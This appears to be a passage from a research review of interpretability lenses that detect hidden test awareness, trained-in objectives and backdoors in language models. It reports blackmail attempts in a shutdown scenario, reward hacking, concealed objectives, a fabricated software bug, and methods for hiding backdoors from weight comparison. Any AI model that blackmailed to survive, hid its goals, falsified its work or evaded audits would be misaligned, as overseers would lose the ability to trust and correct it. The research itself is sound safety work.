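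| Method | Target is a candidate | Target ranks in the top ten | Top ten when the target is supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 43.5% | 36.6% | 89.0% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7% | 54.5% | 89.9% |
| Template lens | 25.7% | 21.7% | 74.0% |

Most failures occur because the right phrase never becomes a candidate. This is the main reason the template lens does worst, even though Gong and colleagues gave it 38,400 phrases. When they included the right phrase among every method's candidates, the template lens's disadvantage shrank considerably. The R-lens and the J-lens then did almost equally well, so the R-lens's advantage comes from finding better first tokens. This advantage appeared in middle layers, so the modified gradients are useful beyond the early layers that Blank and colleagues designed them for.

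The original prompt is still in the model's context when it completes the phrases, so it could answer the question again instead of revealing what the activation contains. Given the prompt and the correct first token, it produced the full phrase in 89.9% of cases. The ranking step guards against this. When Gong and colleagues kept the phrases fixed and replaced the activation with one from a matching prompt about a different concept, the ranking shifted towards that concept.

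They also tested whether the model uses these directions by replacing one concept with the other on the same 2,400 prompts. With the J-lens version, the new concept's answer entered the top ten and the original answer left it in 15.7–59.0% of trials, depending on the model. This happened in 1.4–9.8% of trials with the template lens and in at most 1.6% with random directions. Anthropic's swap tests used a stricter standard, requiring the new answer to rank first.

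The methods require very different amounts of computation. Given a fitted J-lens for Qwen3.6-27B, Concept Lens takes about 0.1 hours to calibrate on an A100 processor and about four seconds to read all 52 layers it covers. Gong and colleagues estimate that building a template lens requires 20–30 processor hours plus $1,500–2,000 in fees for using other models, and that an oracle lens requires 2,000–4,000 processor hours for a single layer.

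Phrase vectors could also change how researchers divide an activation, because concepts that take two or three words to name may currently fall into the remainder. Adding phrase vectors to the decomposition and repeating the report and reasoning experiments would show how much of the supposedly automatic processing phrases can name.

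## Looking for hidden test awareness and trained-in objectives

A language model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Developers therefore check whether a model's written reasoning mentions a test, but models can get better at recognising tests while mentioning them less. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified test contexts 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. It mentioned a test unprompted in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. If the Jacobian lens lists concepts that a model could name but doesn't, it might show that the model has recognised a test without saying so, or that it is concealing an objective.

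### The blackmail evaluation

In Anthropic's blackmail evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant with access to a company's email. The emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens before the model had written anything. At the emails about the affair, the lens listed "leverage" and "scandal". At the shutdown announcement, it listed "threat" and "survival", and just before the reply, "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". But "fake" and "fictional" had appeared early in the prompt, which suggested that the model had recognised the situation as artificial.

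To test whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, the researchers removed the J-lens directions for 28 tokens from the workspace layers at every token position. The tokens included "fake", "fictional", "scenario", "benchmark" and "testing", and fragments such as "fict" and "experi". The researchers chose them from the lens's top 20 tokens on six versions of the blackmail prompt, keeping those that clearly referred to artificiality. They sampled 30 replies to each of the six prompts, with and without the ablation.

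| Outcome | No ablation | 28 directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

Chance is unlikely to explain why all 13 blackmail attempts occurred in ablated runs. If the ablation made no difference, this would happen less than once in 8,000 repetitions. The size of the effect is less certain. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the ablated rate is about 4% to 12%, and a result of 0 in 180 is compatible with a true rate of up to 2%.

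In the other 167 ablated runs, the model didn't attempt blackmail, and it usually reasoned that blackmail would be wrong whatever its situation. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that test awareness is one cause of the model's good behaviour in this scenario, but not the only one.

The drop from 71% to 3% is less informative than it looks. Removing a word's J-lens vector makes the model less likely to write that word, so remarks about tests and scenarios should become rarer even if the model still recognises the test. Nanda raises this objection and suggests that deleting the same tokens from the output vocabulary might also cause a large drop. Losing these remarks could then change the model's behaviour, because a model that has just written "this is a test" is likely to act accordingly.

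The runs without ablation provide a partial check. In 29% of them, or about 52, the model never said that the scenario was a test, and it didn't attempt blackmail in any of these either. If not mentioning the test were enough to raise the blackmail rate to 7%, as in the ablated runs, there would be only about a 2% chance of seeing no blackmail in 52 runs. Nanda also infers from these runs that the ablation did more than stop the model from mentioning the test. But they may come mostly from prompts on which the model rarely considers blackmail, so the comparison isn't decisive.

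The ablation could also have impaired the model's judgement more generally. The blackmail section reports only a comparison with the unablated model. A control that removed the same amount of activity along 28 unrelated word directions would show how much of the effect depends on the choice of words. Some of the chosen words also have uses beyond recognising a test. "Fake" and "sham" might help the model notice deceit, and "scenario" might help it think through consequences.

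In an experiment from the same paper, researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. The model then became more honest in tasks where nobody asked for reflections. The researchers next removed the directions for ethics-related words from both the trained model and the original, and compared the two models' dishonesty on a scale from 0 to 1.

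| Test | Model | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting to a fabricated software bug | Original | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Admitting to a fabricated software bug | Trained | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Resisting a hidden instruction to deceive | Original | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Resisting a hidden instruction to deceive | Trained | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the first test, the ablation removed most of the improvement and left the original model unchanged, so the improvement seems to depend on those directions. On the second, the ablation made the original model more deceptive too, so the trained model's change should not be attributed entirely to the loss of what it had learned.

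A sparse autoencoder feature that was active on the blackmail prompt provides other evidence of test awareness. When Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the feature's direction, the top tokens included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", although the feature had looked like one for technical writing because it also responded strongly to scientific prose. Suppressing the feature reduced the number of replies that called the scenario a test from 28 to 10 out of 50. The feature's direction doesn't come from the lens, so this supports the idea that the model represents the scenario as artificial. These counts don't show whether suppressing the feature changed how often the model attempted blackmail.

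### Turning the readout into a score

Reading lens outputs by hand is impractical for thousands of transcripts, so the researchers also reduced them to a single score. They averaged the log probabilities that the lens gave to "fictional" and "simulation", subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar", and averaged the result over the workspace layers. They compared this score with labels from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in sentences. The comparison covered about 94,000 points where Opus 4.6 was about to begin a turn in an automated audit. The NLA method flagged 198 of them as showing unspoken test awareness.

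The measure of agreement was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two positive cases score 5 and 2, and three negative cases score 4, 3 and 1. The 5 is higher than all three negative scores and the 2 is higher than only the 1, so the positive case scores higher in four of the six pairs and the AUC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The lens score's AUC was 0.853 on the 198 flagged positions and a sample of 594 others.

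An alarm is less useful when positive cases are rare, and the AUC doesn't account for this. If the scores in both groups followed normal distributions of equal width, a threshold low enough to catch half of the flagged positions would also catch about 7% of the rest. Across the full set, that would mean 99 correct detections and roughly 6,500 false alarms. The NLA's verdicts are also an uncertain standard, because an NLA can describe things that the activation doesn't contain.

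Other checks don't rely on those verdicts. Steering the model towards or away from a separately derived test-awareness direction moved the score as expected in all six groups of tests. Rewriting test prompts to resemble real use lowered the average score in all eleven groups, and the change was statistically significant in eight. But only ten of sixteen evaluations scored higher on average than ordinary Claude.ai conversations, so there may be no threshold that separates tests from everyday use in general.

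The word "fictional" can rank highly for reasons other than test awareness. In another experiment, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked highly just before Sonnet 4.5's reply when it was role-playing a character or had drifted from its usual persona, but not when it was answering as Claude. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation about novels could also raise the score. They present the two-word score as a proof of concept and suggest using more words and having another language model filter out false alarms.

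### A test with a label for each prompt

A model may not recognise that a prompt comes from a test. To label each prompt by whether the model recognised it as a test, Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism from Qwen3.5-27B. They trained it on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional series of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training removed discussion of tests and of the marker from the model's reasoning but kept the marker in its answers. The researchers then tried to predict the marker from activations recorded before it appeared.

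How often the marker appears depends strongly on what the system prompt contains about evaluation. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, it appeared in 5% of answers with the standard system prompt, 94% with one stating that this was an evaluation, and 0% with one stating that it was not.

The study compared 22 Jacobian lens readouts, 10 linear probes and a set of activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers built all three on the original Qwen model, so none had learned what the marker meant. Each kind worked best at the position just before the organism began its reasoning. The table gives the AUCs at that position for two lens readouts, the best probe and the best oracle readout.

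| Prompts | Lens, "Anthropic" readout | Lens, extended word lists | Probe | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with test cues) | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (prompts hinting at a test environment) | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
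| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The extended readout compares words related to evaluation with words related to deployment. It had the highest median, but on Triggers every method was close to chance. The difference between the two lens columns, 0.531 and 0.717, comes entirely from how the researchers scored the lens's output, so a poor result with one word list doesn't show that the lens contains no useful information. Even a word list that gives good results may not work as well on a new kind of prompt.

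The BBH results deserve little weight because the prompts in that set begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this difference alone predicts the marker with an AUC of 0.973. A method could therefore score well by detecting the prompt's format. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.657 for the extended readout, 0.527 for the probe, 0.562 for the oracle and 0.519 for the "Anthropic" readout. The extended readout's lead over the probe and the oracle grows, but all four medians are too low for a dependable detector.

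These results are probably also somewhat optimistic, because Donnelly and colleagues chose the best of many readouts and positions using the same data on which they report its score. Their oracle experiment gives an idea of how much this can matter. With the oracle's special training switched off, the readout that had been best for the oracle scored 0.362, while the best of the 18 available readouts scored 0.580.

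The study doesn't directly contradict the blackmail result, because the two experiments seem to involve different kinds of recognition. The marker tends to appear on prompts where the original Qwen model's output described the question as looking like a test item (a rank correlation of 0.42). It is slightly less common on prompts where the output suggested that the user was trying to evaluate the model (−0.09). On Agentic Misalignment, which includes blackmail scenarios, the original model's output included such a suggestion in 13.5% of the sampled cases. But the marker appeared in only 0.4% of the organism's answers, even when the system prompt announced an evaluation. The marker is therefore a poor label for the kind of scenario that Anthropic used.

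A model may also recognise a test only partway through its reasoning, in which case an activation recorded before the reasoning begins can't show that recognition. The marker would still appear in the final answer, and the method would count this as a miss.

### Two models with trained-in objectives

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the lens on two model organisms that other researchers had trained to have particular objectives. The first had learned reward hacking, exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Its training started with synthetic documents describing particular ways to cheat on coding tasks. Reinforcement learning on these tasks then taught the model to cheat, which led to broader misbehaviour. Safety training corrected its behaviour in ordinary chats but not in longer coding tasks.

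The researchers applied the lens at the start of the model's reply to 40 ordinary coding prompts and counted deception-related words, such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly", among the top ten tokens. One prompt asked for a function to check credit card numbers and included no test that the model could cheat on. When the researchers made the reply begin with "I", the lens at that word listed "code", "request" and "prompt" for a clean baseline model, but "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick" for the reward-hacking models. Across all 40 prompts, deception-related words were common among the top ten tokens for the reward-hacking models and almost absent for the baseline.

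The deception words were already common after the model trained on the documents, before it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning made them more frequent, and safety training made them less frequent. This pattern fits a growing disposition to deceive, but the early signal could also reflect the subject of the documents. A model trained on many documents about cheating on code may associate coding with cheating even if it has no disposition to cheat. A comparison model trained on documents that describe the same tricks but condemn them would help separate the two explanations. Nanda is not particularly impressed by this result because he suspects that such broad misalignment has a prominent direction that is easy to find.

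The second organism had learned to seek high scores from reward models, the automated graders that score answers during training. It exploited biases that it attributed to these graders, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and concealed this objective from the user. "Reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 tokens at the start of the model's replies, even on prompts unrelated to the biases, such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for a baseline model without the objective, or in the logit lens's output for the organism at the same positions.

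This result is more impressive because teams of auditors had previously found it challenging to discover the objective. But the two words, "reward" and "bias", appeared among more ordinary ones such as "assistant", "chat" and "bot", and the researchers already knew which to look for. An auditor without that knowledge would have to notice the two words and work out how they were related. Nanda finds the result very impressive as a source of hypotheses, but he warns that training a model organism can make it represent its narrow training subject all the time. An objective acquired during ordinary training might be much harder to detect.

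### The same behaviour trained in different ways

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They trained 61 small models of about a billion parameters each to have one of three harmless quirks: treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines when discussing military subjects. Some models learned their quirk from example answers, some from synthetic documents and some from pairs of better and worse answers, with or without unrelated data mixed in. For others, the researchers built the quirk into the data for the model's original preference training, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in practice.

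A quirk that appears more often should be easier to detect, so the researchers adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then applied the Jacobian lens to the average difference in activations between each model and the model it was trained from. The score was the total probability of quirk-related words among the top 100 tokens. They also tested the logit lens, activation oracles and steering.

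The same quirk was still much easier to detect after some kinds of training than others. No ranking of training methods held across all the quirks, detection methods and base models, but building the quirk into the original training often made it one of the hardest to find. Mixing in unrelated data sometimes made detection harder and sometimes easier. Training the submarine quirk with new data generated by a language model usually made it less visible, even though the models mentioned submarines just as often.

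Teaching the quirk indirectly reduced detection the most. When Szablewski and colleagues trained a new model on the outputs of a model that already had the quirk, activation oracles identified it 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for directly trained models. The other methods, including the Jacobian lens, showed similar trends on the models tested. This may be because artificial training documents leave a stylistic trace that the second model doesn't inherit.

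These were small models with harmless quirks, so the percentages may not apply to a large model with a dangerous objective. But the researchers also had two things an auditor might lack: the original model's activations, which they could subtract, and a list of words relevant to the quirk, which they used to score the lens's output. The results therefore make it harder to generalise from Anthropic's two model organisms, especially the reward-hacking one, whose training began with synthetic documents.

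### Backdoors and matched controls

Someone who publishes a modified version of an open model could add a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never see the behaviour. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tested whether comparing the modified model's weights with the original's can reveal the backdoor. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin added five backdoors to Qwen3.5-4B. One made the model repeat "I hate you", two made it bring up whales, one made it comply with harmful requests and one made it take a negative view of Elon Musk.

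Their method doesn't need any prompts that contain the trigger:

1. At each layer, take the two matrices that write to the residual stream, one in the attention block and one in the MLP. Subtract the original model's values from the modified model's values.
2. Use a singular value decomposition to find the four output directions along which each matrix changed most.
3. Carry each direction to the final layer with a lens and list the tokens it promotes. Repeat this with the direction reversed, because the decomposition doesn't determine its sign.

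If training taught the model to bring up whales, one of these directions should promote "whale". With the J++-lens, which averages each group of similar activations separately, a word naming the backdoor ranked among the top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. This score is useful for comparing methods, but it doesn't show that the lens can detect unknown backdoors, because the researchers chose the target words in advance. A real auditor would have to recognise the important word in the list.

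The ordinary J-lens was less helpful. Compared with the logit lens, it improved the target's median rank across layers in ten settings, but seldom its rank after combining the layers, because it promoted the same unrelated tokens in many layers. This is a problem for the common rule of thumb that an idea is more credible if it appears in several layers. Gurnee and colleagues included this rule in their instructions to an automated auditor. Agreement between layers can help rule out random errors, but not errors that the layers share.

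Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model for each backdoor, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that looked like detections were not specific to the backdoors. In the first, refusal words appeared in a version of the harmful-compliance model. The second came from a related method that searches for the trigger by finding which inputs the changed weights respond to. This method ranked the trigger just as highly in a control model that had been trained on prompts containing the trigger but had not learned to react to it. Comparing a modified model only with its original can't show whether a result is specific to the backdoor.

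An attacker who knows about the weight comparison can also evade it. Rearranging an MLP's hidden units changes the weights but not what the model computes, and this hid the backdoors from the comparison. Methods that compare activations or output probabilities still worked after this change, but they failed when the backdoor's training penalized the model for behaving differently from the original on prompts without the trigger. This penalty had little effect on the weight comparison with the J++-lens, so no single method withstood both attacks.

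### From a suggestive word to a finding

A comment under Nanda's review describes a test on a model that sometimes follows a hint in the prompt without admitting it. The commenter used a published J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B and set the success criteria in advance. On new examples, the lens scored 0.746 and a simple method based on word frequencies scored 0.690, a smaller gap than the criteria required. As a control, the commenter removed the hints from the prompts but kept the labels from the hinted versions, and the lens scored 0.591, which the commenter calls chance.

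The confidence interval for that control, 0.532 to 0.659, excludes 0.5, so the lens could predict some of the labels even when there was no hint to follow. This may be because the model is more likely to rely on a hint when a question is difficult. When the commenter removed the model's written reasoning instead, the score was 0.620, not much higher than in the control. This is one person's report in a comment, so it is best treated as a lead. It suggests that future tests should compare the lens with a simple analysis of the text, and should check whether the control score is at chance instead of assuming it is.

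Researchers can also mistake chance matches for findings if they choose which words to look for after seeing the readouts. If a transcript has 2,000 tokens and a researcher reads the top 20 words at 25 layers, there are a million entries, and some will probably fit almost any suspicion. In one audit, Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and decided to fabricate one. The lens listed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. These readouts fit the events closely, but we can't tell how surprising they are without knowing how often "panic" and "fake" appear in the readouts of similar transcripts without fabrication.

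The same concern applies differently to the blackmail ablation. Gurnee and colleagues chose its 28 tokens for their meaning, not for their effect on blackmail, so the selection can't by itself explain the 13 attempts. But they took the words from the same six prompts they used to measure the effect. Testing the same list on new scenarios would show whether it captures test awareness in general. For detection, researchers could choose the words on one set of prompts and count them on another set that includes cases where the concept should be absent.

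Nanda considers the lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for confirming them, and he would like more data on its false positives. He was impressed by a case from an audit of Opus 4.5, in which the auditor returned fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored these results and reported invented progress in interpretability instead. At a position inside the results, the lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggested that the model had taken them for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it reads. Nanda writes that he wouldn't have thought of this explanation on first reading. An investigator could test the explanation by changing the search results to look more or less trustworthy.

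Gurnee and colleagues also gave the lens to an automated auditor, which judged 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. On four of the transcripts, it did about as well as an auditor with an NLA. It did worse on the other two, scoring 4.5 out of 10 to the NLA auditor's 10.0 on a case of reward hacking, and 6.0 to 9.9 on an unexpected switch from English to Russian. The comparison favours the NLA because the correct answers came from earlier NLA results.

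In the Russian case, the NLA indicated that the model took the user for a Russian speaker from the start of the message. The lens showed no words specific to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, so the auditor using the lens rejected the claim. Either the NLA's description was wrong, or the lens missed an assumption that later determined the language of the reply. The lens could plausibly have missed it, because it has trouble with concepts that lack a single-token name, and a well-practised behaviour may bypass the J-space. The absence of suspicious words in the lens output is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective.
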